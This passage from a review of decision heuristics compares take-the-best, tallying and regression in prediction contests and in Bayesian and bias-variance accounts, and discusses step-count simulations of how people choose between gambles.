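| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART (a standard method for growing decision trees) | 74.6% |
| TTB | 74.3% |
| Single best cue, guessing on ties | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

TTB was only 0.4 points behind logistic regression, but only 0.9 points ahead of a rule that never consults a second cue. A numerical first cue separates almost every pair, so TTB rarely uses a second. Contests with numerical cues therefore mostly measure how well one good cue predicts. Contests with yes/no cues are a better test of TTB's step-by-step search, but they put regression at a disadvantage.

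This larger collection partly addresses the worry that TTB's supporters had picked favourable problems. Şimşek and Buckmann took data from online repositories, textbooks, statistics competitions and individual scientists, and many of the smaller sets covered a complete population, such as the 29 islands of the Galápagos. Most of the data sets, though, came from two earlier studies of simple rules. Şimşek had also found that dominance is common in real data sets, which helps explain why such different methods perform so similarly.

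In the reviews of *Learning From Small Samples* published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer objected that a claim to come close to the best models requires comparison with powerful models. The reviewer considered plain logistic regression too weak and noted that it lacked terms for combinations of cues. The reviewer also suspected that CART was underperforming because Şimşek and Buckmann had used its default settings.

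Şimşek and Buckmann replied that CART does adapt to each problem, because it cuts each tree back to suit the data set and the amount of training data. They also reran the contest with support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes. At most sample sizes, TTB did as well as the support vector machines or slightly worse. The support vector machines won throughout on some data sets, and TTB and tallying won throughout on others. This answered only part of the objection, because Şimşek and Buckmann used the linear version of the method, which does not look for combinations of cues either.

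*Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (Buckmann and Şimşek, 2017) added random forests to the comparison, which pool the votes of many decision trees and can pick up combinations of cues. Across 56 data sets, the simple rules were on average a few percentage points less accurate than the best method, though in many data sets a simple rule was the most accurate at some or all training sizes. These averages suggest that a good machine-learning method usually beats the simple rules by a small margin when there is enough data, but the most accurate method could not be predicted without knowing the data set.

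Sample size explains part of the variation. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) describes a version of TTB that assigns probabilities to its choices and was more accurate than logistic regression on homelessness, professors' salaries and German cities. On a much larger data set about car mileage, logistic regression was the best method at every training size except the smallest. The probabilistic rule did considerably better on that data set once it could learn how large a cue difference had to be to count. Ignoring very small differences made it slightly worse on homelessness and salaries.

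Machine learning has advanced since these contests, so the small gap that Buckmann and Şimşek found may be larger against today's best prediction methods. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes an assistant that works out which object a person means by an ambiguous request, such as putting "a fruit" on the table. The assistant combines logical reasoning with three simple measures of context, and it outperformed systems based on large language models. But it scores candidates on several factors and draws on a structured store of knowledge about objects and users, so its success is weak evidence about one-reason rules.

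### Learning from very few cases

Şimşek and Buckmann also tested how accuracy grows with experience. They added one training pair at a time and never used an object in more than one pair. Earlier studies had counted training objects instead, which makes experience hard to measure. Going from five objects to six raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 15, but those 15 pairs share objects, so they contain less information than 15 separate ones.

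Tallying was generally the most accurate method when there were very few training pairs, probably because it requires learning only the cue directions. It beat the support vector machines with up to seven training pairs but fell behind them with more. In a 2010 contest, TTB was the most robust method for training sets of 3 to 10 objects, but Şimşek and Buckmann point out that the contest did not include tallying with numerical cues.

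The averages at larger training sizes come from fewer data sets, because many sets run out of unused objects. All 63 could supply one training pair, but only 34 could supply 20, and 11 could supply 100. The right-hand end of the average learning curve therefore describes only large data sets.

Şimşek and Buckmann explain the fast start with some simple probability. Take a cue that points the right way in a share p of the pairs it separates. After one such pair, a learner who assumes that the cue always works as it did that time has the right direction with probability p. The learner's chance of judging the next pair correctly is

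p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p).

The first term is the chance of learning the right direction and then meeting a pair on which the cue is right, and the second is the chance of learning the wrong direction and then meeting a pair on which the cue is wrong. With p = .80, a learner who has seen one pair judges a new pair correctly with probability .68, against .80 for someone who knows the direction. After three pairs, a learner who goes with the majority has the right direction with probability .90 and judges a new pair correctly with probability .74. After five pairs, the probability of a correct judgment is .77. Even in the worst case, a cue with p of about .71, a learner who has seen one pair reaches 83% of the best possible accuracy.

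People often know a cue's direction without any training pairs. For example, most would guess that cities with high unemployment tend to have more homeless people. This knowledge helps every simple rule, and tallying most of all.

### The cost of finding a cue order

A person using TTB may look up only three or four facts to compare two cities, but someone first has to find the cue order. Critics say the rule's simplicity hides this work. The psychologist Ben Newell argued in 2005 that TTB depends on a great deal of calculation done beforehand. Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas calculated in 2008 that ranking the nine German-city cues would take 30,627 comparisons (3,403 pairs of cities times nine cues).

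Finding the best order is harder still. Nine cues can be put in 362,880 orders, and 19 cues, the most in the 1999 contest, in about 1.2 × 10^17. Each cue can also point in either of two directions. Michael Schmitt and Martignon proved in 2006 that finding the order with the highest accuracy on known data is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

TTB avoids this search by ranking cues by validity, which takes one calculation per cue. Greedy ordering falls between the two methods. It starts with the most valid cue, sets aside all the pairs that this cue separates, picks the cue with the highest validity on the remaining pairs, and repeats. Greedy ordering therefore accounts for overlap between cues.

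Martignon and Hoffrage compared these orders on the German cities. When they fitted all 83 cities, the best order was right on 75.8% of pairs, the greedy order on 75.6%, the validity order on 74.2% and a random order on 70.0%. The validity order therefore achieved most of the possible improvement over a random one. They then calculated the orders from one half of the cities and tested them on the other half, over 100 random splits. As Gigerenzer and colleagues stress, the validity order predicted the test half better than the order that had been best on the training half, because that order had been tuned partly to accidents in the training cities.

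The results were similar in the larger collection of 63 data sets. In fitting, greedy ordering was as accurate as the best order, or very close to it, in every data set, and validity ordering was close to greedy ordering in all but a handful. The differences grew somewhat when Şimşek and Buckmann split the numerical cues at the median, because the later cues then decided more of the comparisons. In prediction, validity ordering was at least as good as greedy ordering at every training size in 57 data sets, and better at some sizes in 35 of those. Greedy ordering was better in four, and in the remaining two it overtook validity ordering as the training data grew. The difficulty of finding the best order therefore matters little for predicting new cases.

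Şimşek and Buckmann reply that a good cue order does not require all 30,627 comparisons. Suppose two cues are right 80% and 70% of the time, and the learner sees one pair that both cues separate. The learner then has only a 55% chance of ranking the cues correctly. But the ranking matters little when the cues are this similar, and the learner's chance of being right on a new pair is 75.5%, compared with 80% under the correct ranking. When the cues differ more, a wrong ranking lowers accuracy more but is also less likely. For any two cues, accuracy after three training pairs is at least 91% of the maximum.

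The reply is convincing for cues that often separate the options but weaker for cues that rarely do, because the calculation counts only the pairs a cue separates. The national-capital cue separates 82 of the 3,403 city pairs, so a person drawing pairs at random would see about 41 on average before meeting one that taught them anything about the cue. A person who knows that Berlin is very large does not need to learn the cue's validity this way, but someone in an unfamiliar field might.

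Researchers have also sought learning methods that a person could plausibly carry out. Todd and Dieckmann studied simple ways of building a cue order one comparison at a time. Schulz and colleagues started from the building blocks of simple decision rules and used approximate Bayesian computation, which tries many candidate rules and favours those that reproduce the answers seen so far. TTB emerged from this process without being specified in advance, though they call this result a first proof of concept. Şimşek and Buckmann (2017), in *On Learning Decision Heuristics*, examined how each new training example changes the uncertainty in what a rule has learned. This led them to a family of rules that includes TTB and tallying as special cases.

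In the 1999 contest, Minimalist, which tries the cues in random order, was six percentage points less accurate than TTB in both fitting and prediction. Tallying, which also needs no order, was only two points less accurate. Someone who knows the direction of each cue but not which cue is best would thus do better to count them all than to try them at random and stop at the first that discriminates.

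## Why using less information can reduce error

In the contests, regression usually fitted the training data better than TTB, but when there were few training cases, it often predicted new cases less accurately. Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's error into parts.

### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine drawing many samples of past cases and letting a method learn from each. The method's average prediction over all those samples may differ from the true pattern, and that difference is its bias. The predictions from individual samples also scatter around their average, and the amount of scatter is the variance. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. For squared prediction errors,

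total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose an outcome depends on two cues, each scored +1 or −1. It equals 3 times the first cue plus the second, plus noise with a variance of 10. One forecaster doesn't know this and always gives both cues a weight of 2. These weights are wrong but never vary. Apart from noise, the prediction is right when the cues have the same sign and off by 2 when they differ, so the squared bias averages 2. Another forecaster estimates both weights by regression from n past cases, in which the four combinations of cue values are equally common. These estimates have no bias, but each has a variance of 10/n, which adds 20/n to the average squared error.

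| Past cases | Error with fixed weights | Error with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 | 0 + 5 + 10 = 15 |
| 8 | 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 | 0 + 2.5 + 10 = 12.5 |
| 20 | 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 | 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 |
| 40 | 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 | 0 + 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 |

The fixed weights do better with fewer than ten past cases and worse with more than ten. When someone compares two options, an error in a weight matters only if it changes which option ranks higher. The share of wrong choices is therefore not simply the sum of bias and variance, but there is still a trade-off between the two.

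Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off by fitting curves to samples of 30 observations from London's daily temperatures in 2000. The more bends they allowed a curve to have, the better it fitted the sample, but a curve with at most three bends predicted the other days best. They then invented a location whose true temperature curve had two bends. A curve with only one bend still predicted better than a curve with up to nine, even though only the more flexible curve could match the true pattern.

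### Why take-the-best can have low variance

Practically any rival method can reproduce any choices take-the-best makes. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that take-the-best cannot outperform its rivals by having less bias, so if it predicts better, it must have less variance. They attribute the lower variance to its search rule, which ignores how the cues depend on one another.

Greedy ordering accounts for these dependencies, but because it uses only the pairs that are still undecided, it has less data for each later cue. Suppose someone learns from ten objects, which form 45 pairs, and each cue separates half of the pairs independently of the others. Without greedy ordering, the validity of the fourth cue is estimated from about 22 pairs. Under greedy ordering, it is estimated from only about three, because the first three cues have already settled all but five or six pairs and the fourth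 separates about half of those. When Gigerenzer and Brighton gave TTB a greedy order on the city problem, its accuracy fell to about that of the neural network, nearest-neighbour and decision-tree methods.

They also compared the two orders in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. In the first, every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible, but the cues differed in how many pairs they separated, and TTB did better. In the second, the cues were unrelated to one another and had noncompensatory weights, so TTB provably has no bias there, yet greedy ordering did better. Nearly all of the difference in both environments came from variance.

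A likely reason for the second result is that greedy ordering made the right order easier to find. If the answer is an exact weighted sum with noncompensatory weights, the second cue is always right on the pairs that the first leaves undecided. Over all the pairs it separates, however, it is wrong whenever the first cue points the other way, so its validity is only .75 if the cues are unrelated and each separates half the pairs. Ignoring dependencies between cues therefore does not always reduce variance, though it often helps on real data.

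Tallying reduces variance further by not estimating weights at all. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a 1975 finding by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that equal weights beat regression when the cues together explained at most half of the variation in the outcome, there were ten or fewer objects per cue, and the cues were correlated. With a noisy outcome and few objects, the estimated weights vary widely from sample to sample. Correlated cues make them vary more because their separate contributions are hard to estimate.

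### Tallying as a limit of Bayesian regression

The bias–variance account shows how a crude rule can beat regression, but it does not show that ignoring information is the best way to reduce variance. Parpart, Jones and Love argue in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that it is not, and treat simple rules as extreme cases of Bayesian regression. Bayesian regression starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible weight before seeing the data, and updates it with the data.

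Their starting point is ridge regression, a standard way to limit overfitting. Each training pair has a score on every cue: +1 if the cue favours the left option, −1 if it favours the right one, and 0 if it favours neither. The outcome is +1 or −1. Ordinary regression finds the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimizes

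sum of squared errors + θ × (sum of squared weights).

A Bayesian gets the same weights by assuming in advance that each one comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation η. A smaller η is a stronger prior and corresponds to a larger θ.

To get tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the decider knows the direction of every cue. They therefore cut the normal distribution off at zero, so that no weight can have the wrong sign, and call the result the half-ridge model. Then they let η shrink towards zero. All the weights shrink with it, but a comparison depends only on their relative sizes, so they can divide each weight by η. The data's influence on this rescaled weight is proportional to η and disappears in the limit. Every rescaled weight then equals the average of the half-normal prior, √(2/π) or about 0.80, so the model is exactly tallying with known directions.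 With a very weak prior, the model instead becomes ordinary regression with the signs of the weights fixed.

### Take-the-best as a limit

TTB ignores how cues depend on each other but uses their validities, so Parpart and colleagues needed a different prior. Their second model predicts the same outcome once for each cue. Each prediction has a direct weight for its own cue and cross-weights for the others. The prior pulls only the cross-weights towards zero.

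With no prior, every copy is the same ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong one, the cross-weights vanish and each copy becomes a regression on a single cue. If that cue is right in R training pairs and wrong in W, its weight is

(R − W) / (R + W) = 2v − 1,

where v is its validity. A validity of .87 gives a weight of .74. The model multiplies each weight by the cue's score on the new pair, finds the largest result in absolute size, and chooses the option it favours. Cues that do not separate the options produce zero, so the largest result belongs to the most valid cue that does separate them. This is TTB. If the model instead counts how many results favour each option, the limit is tallying.

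The link to Bayesian inference is weaker for TTB than for tallying. The prior removes the dependencies between cues, but it does not imply the rule of following the largest result, which is what makes TTB a one-reason strategy. Adding up the same results would give WADD with weights of 2v − 1. Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is misspecified, because it treats one outcome as several. A Bayesian model is guaranteed to make the best use of new data only if its assumptions are correct, so the guarantee does not apply to this model.

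### Models between the extremes

Parpart and colleagues tested priors of about 20 strengths on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 pairs and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits. For the half-ridge model, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in all 20 data sets at every training size. The model with cross-weights also usually did best at an intermediate strength, whether it decided by the largest result or by counting results.

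The earlier successes of the simple rules replicated. With 10 or 20 training pairs, take-the-best (TTB) beat ordinary regression in 18 of the 20 data sets and tallying beat it in 11. TTB also won on house prices with 20 training pairs but lost with 100. When tallying and regression were both given the correct cue directions, regression did better. Part of tallying's advantage in the earlier comparisons therefore came from regression getting some directions wrong.

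The forecasting example shows why the best model tends to lie in the middle. Suppose someone averages the two sets of weights, giving the fixed ones a share s and the estimated ones the rest. The error on top of the noise is then

2s² + (1 − s)² × 20/n.

With ten past cases, an even split reduces this error to 1, from 2 for either set of weights alone. With four cases, the best share for the fixed weights is 5/7, which gives an error of about 1.4, compared with 2 for the fixed weights alone and 5 for the estimated ones. For any number of cases, some average of the two does better than both. Under squared error, accuracy should peak at an intermediate mix, so finding such a peak is little evidence about any particular data set.

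It is harder to know in advance where the peak is. In the example with four cases, giving the fixed weights a share below 3/7 is worse than using them alone. Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strengths by looking at accuracy on the test pairs, which a learner could not do. They did not test whether someone with only ten training pairs could choose a strength good enough to beat TTB. But the peak was in roughly the same place at all three training sizes, so a learner might be able to carry over a suitable strength from similar problems.

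These results leave the contest findings intact but undermine one conclusion drawn from them. Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote that, given less-is-more effects, minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" even if those strategies took no time or effort. That holds if the only complex strategy available gives its estimates too much weight. A strategy that uses all the cues but gives less weight to estimates based on few cases can do better than both that strategy and the simple rule. Both sides agree that a rule does well when its built-in assumptions suit the environment.

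### Free information and the ideal Bayesian

Less-is-more effects seem to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which states that someone who can make a free observation before deciding never expects to do worse by making it. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces a forerunner of the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also proved that free information can be expected to help, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published in 1990, sixty years after his death.

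Without the observation, the decider picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The observation lets the decider pick the best option for each possible finding instead. Keeping the original option whatever the finding would give the same expected payoff as before, so picking the best option for each finding cannot give a lower one. It gives a higher one if some finding would change the choice.

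When three independent cues with validities of .80, .75 and .70 all separate a pair, TTB is right 80% of the time. Adding up the log-odds means following the majority of the cues, which is right 84.5% of the time. With validities of .90, .70 and .60, the weights are noncompensatory and both methods are right 90% of the time.

Good's theorem assumes that the observation and the thinking it requires are free, and that making the observation does not affect the outcome. It also assumes that the decider has precise probabilities for everything relevant, updates them by the rules of probability, and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. The expected benefit is calculated from the decider's own probabilities, so it is a real average gain only if those probabilities are about right.

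In the prediction contests, the assumption about probabilities fails, even though cue values are available without penalty and looking at them does not change how large a city is. Ordinary regression treats the weights that best fit past cases as exact. In Bayesian terms, it assumes in advance that huge weights are as likely as small ones, which hardly anyone would believe about using a soccer team to predict a city's population.

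Free information can be harmful when people act on wrong probabilities. Suppose someone believes that three cues have validities of .80, .75 and .70, but the second and third are right only 55% of the time. Following the majority is then right about 70% of the time, while using the first cue alone is right 80% of the time. An ideal Bayesian who knew how uncertain those validities were would have discounted them. Good's theorem is therefore compatible with the contest results, because it applies to deciders who judge their evidence correctly, while TTB beats people and programs that misjudge theirs. When gathering information takes time, effort or money, even an ideal decider may do better to stop early.

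Good's proof requires precise probabilities, which not everyone can supply. Someone might be able to say only that a cue's validity is between .55 and .80. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for people with such imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for handling them. The result depends on an assumption about how these people approach a series of choices, which the paper acknowledges may be controversial.

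### A Bayesian version of take-the-best

*Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* combines take-the-best (TTB), a one-reason rule, with Bayesian learning. Its model assumes that some TTB rule produces the answers, with a fixed chance that any answer is flipped. Before seeing data, the model treats all cue orders and directions as equally likely, which gives about 186 million possible rules for nine cues. Each training pair raises the probability of the rules that got it right. To judge a new pair, the model averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their current probabilities.

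This averaging lets the model use several cues for a single prediction, because different cue orders can make different cues decisive. Its good results against logistic regression therefore support assuming that TTB-like rules fit those data while remaining cautious about which rule is right. They do not show that deciding on one cue is best, and they cannot explain where TTB comes from, because the model assumes the form of TTB from the start.

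### Uncertainty about one's own evidence

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tries to derive early stopping from a different source, active inference. In this theory from neuroscience, an agent chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, a score that combines expected outcomes with expected changes in belief. Bogdan's agent does not know how precise its evidence is. From each new cue, it learns something about the world and something about the precision of its evidence. Bogdan counts the first as a benefit and the second as a penalty, so the agent should stop when the next cue's penalty exceeds its benefit.

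The result depends on penalizing this self-knowledge. Bogdan notes that using expected utility instead of expected free energy "would dissolve" the result. The derivation therefore does not conflict with Good's theorem, and it does not show that an agent who stops early predicts more accurately.

The proof also has a gap. It requires that the cost of each further cue does not shrink, but the lemma it cites shows only that the total cost never falls. For large numbers of cues, Bogdan's formula makes the total grow only about as fast as half the logarithm of the number of cues, so each additional cue adds less cost than the one before. Bogdan's simpler model with yes/no cues has a different problem. In that model, a cue carries information about the uncertain quantity only through what it reveals about the right answer, so it can never reveal more about that quantity than about the answer.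 Bogdan's formula then implies that another cue never does harm, yet the paper reports cases in which the agent should stop after one cue or look at none.

Even if the proof held, the stopping points would be far from one-reason decisions. In Bogdan's simulations with 30 cues, the agent stopped after 5 to 30 cues, depending on its uncertainty. A second set of calculations for similar levels of uncertainty put the stopping points between 22 and 29.

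Bogdan also ran an experiment on seven language models, using longer written reasoning as a substitute for more cues. Instructions to reason at greater length lowered accuracy by an estimated 17 percentage points on questions with no settled answer, but had almost no effect on questions with definite answers. On the unsettled questions, a model was counted as accurate if it recognized that there was no definite answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people who consult fewer cues make better predictions.

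Bogdan proves that the agent and someone using take-the-best make identical choices when the log-odds weights are noncompensatory. This doesn't show a gain in accuracy, because weighing every cue leads to the same choices under that condition.

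## Simulations that count the steps of a decision

When the probabilities of gambles are stated, there is nothing to estimate, and WADD always picks the one with the highest expected value. A simpler rule is therefore better only if it gives up little money and saves a lot of work. In the 1980s, researchers measured both by running choice rules on thousands of computer-generated gambles.

### Gambles with nearly equal probabilities

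In 1980, the psychologist Warren Thorngate programmed ten simple rules and ran them on random sets of two, four or eight gambles, each with two, four or eight outcomes. Most of the rules, including some that ignored the probabilities, regularly picked the gamble with the highest expected value and almost never the one with the lowest. *Strategies and heuristics in individual decision-making* (Pidgeon, 1985) reports that, for two gambles with four outcomes each, equal weighting picked the better gamble 84% of the time and comparing only the worst payoffs did so 77% of the time. Thorngate concluded that people can often choose well with "scant regard for the subtleties of accurate probability estimation".

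Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, showed that this conclusion depended on how Thorngate had generated the probabilities. Thorngate drew one random number per outcome and divided each by their sum. This tends to make the probabilities similar, and ignoring probabilities makes little difference when they are nearly equal. With four outcomes, the method gives some outcome a probability above .5 in only one gamble in six, and with eight outcomes in about one in 5,000.

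Johnson and Payne used this method for half of their problems. For the other half, they drew the first probability from between 0 and 1, drew each later one from the probability that remained, and gave the last outcome the rest. At least half of these gambles have an outcome with a probability above .5. The table shows how often two rules picked the gamble with the highest expected value, averaged over problem sizes. Because each gamble had its own probabilities, the second rule compares each gamble's payoff on its own most probable outcome.

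| Rule | Thorngate's method | More unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 75% | 61% |
| Most probable outcome only | 63% | 74% |

With eight outcomes and unequal probabilities, the gap between the two rules widened, with scores of 50% and 70%. The pattern was similar when Johnson and Payne assumed that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before.

### Counting steps

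Johnson and Payne measured the work each rule takes by counting elementary information processes, as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had proposed. These are small mental steps, such as moving to the next item, reading it, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option. Johnson and Payne wrote each rule as a short program of if–then instructions and had the computer count every step.

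In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) work through such a count for four job candidates with three attributes each. The table applies the same method to four gambles that have four outcomes each and share one set of probabilities, and it adds a move for every item read.

| Step | WADD | Equal weighting | Lexicographic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
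| Move | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Read | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Multiply | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Compare | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 95 | 47 | 22 |

Someone using WADD reads a probability and a payoff for each of the 16 cells, multiplies them, adds up the products for each gamble and compares the four totals. Someone using the lexicographic rule, which is TTB in gamble studies, reads the four probabilities, finds the largest in three comparisons, then reads the four payoffs in that row and finds the largest in another three. The work grows with the number of gambles times the number of outcomes under WADD, but with their sum under the lexicographic rule. For eight gambles with eight outcomes, the same count gives 383 steps for WADD and 46 for the lexicographic rule.

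This saving depends on the gambles sharing the same probabilities. In Johnson and Payne's study, the rule that used only the most probable outcome had to find that outcome separately in every gamble, and it took 114 steps on average, compared with 145 for the full expected-value calculation.

### Relative accuracy

The share of best choices treats a near miss like a blunder, so Johnson and Payne added a second measure, relative accuracy:

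(EV of the rule's choice − EV of a random choice) / (EV of WADD's choice − EV of a random choice)

EV stands for expected value. WADD scores 1 by definition, and random choice scores 0 on average. Payne and colleagues generated the following problem with the same techniques.

| Probability | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C | Gamble D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .86 | $7.76 | $7.78 | $7.06 | $7.88 |
| .09 | $7.43 | $2.05 | $1.79 | $0.81 |
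| .03 | $5.41 | $8.99 | $1.48 | $1.21 |
| .02 | $8.39 | $7.29 | $3.53 | $2.09 |
| Expected value | $7.67 | $7.29 | $6.35 | $6.93 |

A random choice is worth $7.06 on average. WADD leads to gamble A, worth $7.67, which is 61 cents more. The lexicographic rule leads to gamble D, worth $6.93, because it pays 10 cents more than its nearest rival on the most probable outcome. The rule's relative accuracy here is (6.93 − 7.06)/(7.67 − 7.06), or about −.2, worse than choosing at random. Dispersion is high in this problem, but the payoffs on the top row are too close together for that row alone to show which gamble is best. Such cases are unusual enough that the rule still does well on average.

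### Ten strategies in 288 conditions

Payne and colleagues extended the simulation to ten strategies and gave all the gambles in a problem the same outcome probabilities. Four of the strategies were WADD, equal weighting, the lexicographic rule and random choice. The other six were:

- **Lexicographic semi-order:** treat gambles as tied if they come within a set margin of the best payoff, then go on to the next most probable outcome. A margin of 50 cents would leave A, B and D tied in the problem above, and the second row would then decide for A.
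- **Elimination by aspects:** start with the most probable outcome, drop every gamble that pays less than a cutoff, and repeat with the next outcome until one gamble is left.
- **Majority of confirming dimensions:** compare two gambles at a time and keep the one that pays more on more of the outcomes.
- **Satisficing:** take the first gamble whose payoffs all reach a cutoff, or a random one if none does.
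- **Two combinations:** eliminate gambles until three or fewer remain, then finish with WADD or with the majority rule.

The problems had two, five or eight gambles and two, five or eight outcomes. Dispersion was low or high. Some sets could include dominated gambles, meaning gambles that another gamble beats or equals on every outcome, and others could not. With two cutoff values and four time limits, there were 288 conditions, each with 200 random problems. The table shows relative accuracy without a time limit and the average number of steps.

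| Strategy | Steps | Low dispersion, dominated gambles possible | High dispersion, dominated gambles possible | Low dispersion, none dominated | High dispersion, none dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADD | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | 85 | .89 | .67 | .41 | .27 |
| Lexicographic rule | 60 | .69 | .90 | .67 | .90 |
| Lexicographic semi-order | 78–81 | .71 | .87 | .64 | .77 |
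| Elimination by aspects | 82–88 | .67 | .66 | .54 | .56 |
| Majority of confirming dimensions | 140–148 | .62 | .48 | .07 | .09 |
| Satisficing | 49–61 | .32 | .31 | .03 | .07 |
| Elimination, then WADD | 102–106 | .84 | .79 | .69 | .66 |
| Elimination, then majority | 86–89 | .69 | .59 | .29 | .31 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With high dispersion, the lexicographic rule achieved 90% of WADD's gain over random choice with 38% of the steps. Every other strategy except WADD was less accurate, and only random choice and satisficing ever took fewer steps. Satisficing did so only when dominated gambles were possible, and it then achieved 31% of the gain. Someone who cared about both accuracy and effort therefore had little reason to use anything but the lexicographic rule or WADD. With low dispersion and dominated gambles possible, equal weighting achieved 89% of the gain with 53%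 of the steps, while the lexicographic rule achieved 69% of the gain.

The step counts may even overstate the lexicographic rule's effort relative to WADD's. With the earlier table's counting method, the lexicographic rule would average 28 steps over these problem sizes instead of 60, and WADD would average 149 instead of 160.

Dispersion greatly changed the accuracy of the rules but hardly changed their step counts. Someone who cared only about saving effort would therefore have no reason to switch rules when dispersion changed. Payne and colleagues used this point to interpret their experiments with people.

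### Why dominated gambles matter

When no gamble was dominated, equal weighting lost more than half of its relative accuracy, the majority rule and satisficing fell almost to chance, and the lexicographic rule lost almost no accuracy. Johnson and Payne had found the same pattern and concluded that many simple rules did well because they screened out plainly inferior gambles.

Dominated gambles are common in small random problems. Among eight randomly drawn gambles with two outcomes, fewer than three on average are undominated, and almost any sensible rule avoids the rest. Once the dominated gambles are removed, a gamble that pays more on one outcome must pay less on another. With two gambles and two outcomes, each then pays more on exactly one outcome, so the majority rule always produces a tie. Equal weighting goes wrong when a large payoff on an improbable outcome makes up for a small one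 on a probable outcome. The lexicographic rule relies only on the most probable outcome carrying most of the weight, so it doesn't need one gamble to be better on every outcome.

The merit of equal weighting therefore depends on how often real choices include dominated options. Johnson and Payne did not think this frequency was obvious, and noted an argument that people disregard such options before weighing the others.

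### Choosing against the clock

Payne and colleagues simulated time pressure by limiting each decision to 150, 100 or 50 steps. When the steps ran out, WADD, equal weighting and the majority rule chose the best gamble found so far. The lexicographic, elimination and satisficing rules picked at random among the gambles not yet ruled out. The table gives relative accuracy for problems in which dominated gambles were possible.

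| Strategy | Low dispersion: 150 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps | High dispersion: 150 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADD | .91 | .80 | .28 | .91 | .80 | .28 |
| Equal weighting | .88 | .82 | .72 | .66 | .65 | .55 |
| Lexicographic rule | .70 | .69 | .47 | .90 | .90 | .59 |
| Elimination by aspects | .70 | .68 | .49 | .76 | .73 | .65 |
| Elimination, then WADD | .86 | .79 | .43 | .86 | .82 | .48 |

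WADD does poorly when steps are limited because it finishes one gamble before starting the next. Payne and colleagues' step totals for it fit the formula N × (6M + 2), for N gambles with M outcomes each, so evaluating one gamble with eight outcomes takes 50 steps. With eight such gambles, a person limited to 50 steps learns the expected value of the first and nothing about the other seven, and choosing the first is no better than choosing at random. By the same formula, a person can complete WADD within 50 steps in only one of the nine problem sizes, within 100 steps in four and within 150 in five.

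Someone using the lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects checks every gamble's payoff on the most probable outcome first, so an interruption reduces accuracy less. With 100 steps and high dispersion, the lexicographic rule was already more accurate than WADD. With 50 steps, elimination by aspects was the most accurate strategy, or tied for most accurate, in three of the four environments. The exception was low dispersion with dominated gambles possible, where equal weighting reached .72.

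Small differences in these tables mean little. With high dispersion, elimination by aspects scored .66 with no time limit but .76 with a limit of 150 steps, and a limit should not make a rule more accurate. The sharp drop in WADD's score at 50 steps is far too large to be an accident.

### Limits of the step counts

Payne and colleagues took their ten strategies from earlier research, so the simulation can rank those ten but cannot rule out a better one. Small changes to a rule can greatly affect its accuracy. Earlier simulations used a version of elimination by aspects that ignored the probabilities, and its relative accuracy was about 30%. Starting with the most probable outcome roughly doubled that. The margin and cutoffs came from a pilot run that tried three values of each.

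The gambles were also artificial. Pidgeon objected that Thorngate had not explained how the random gambles related to decisions outside the laboratory. The objection applies to the later simulations too, because their payoffs were unrelated to the probabilities, whereas in a lottery the largest prizes are the least likely.

Counting all steps equally is another simplification. Johnson and Payne took estimates from other research of about 0.2 seconds for a move, 0.3 for reading or comparing, 0.9 for adding and 1.2 for multiplying. Totals based on these times correlated at .97 with the plain step counts, which they considered good enough. Despite the high correlation, the two measures can give quite different ratios between rules. For four gambles with four outcomes, WADD takes about 48 seconds by these estimates and the lexicographic rule about 6. The lexicographic rule needs 23% of WADD's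 steps but only 13% of its time, so the simulated time limits were too lenient for WADD.

Bettman and colleagues tested the step counts on seven adults, whom they trained to use six of the strategies on problems with two to six job candidates. The software opened a box of information only if it was the next one in the strategy. A model that gave each kind of step its own weight predicted decision times and participants' effort ratings well. After training, participants still chose the wrong candidate in 11% of trials, and WADD and elimination by aspects accounted for more than half of the errors. The simulated WADD makes no arithmetic mistakes, so its perfect score is the best that people using it could achieve.

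Choosing a strategy can itself take effort, which the step counts leave out. Johnson and Payne recognized that this could lead to an infinite regress, in which people must decide how to decide how to decide. They suggested that people learn from experience which strategies suit which problems, instead of weighing up strategies each time.

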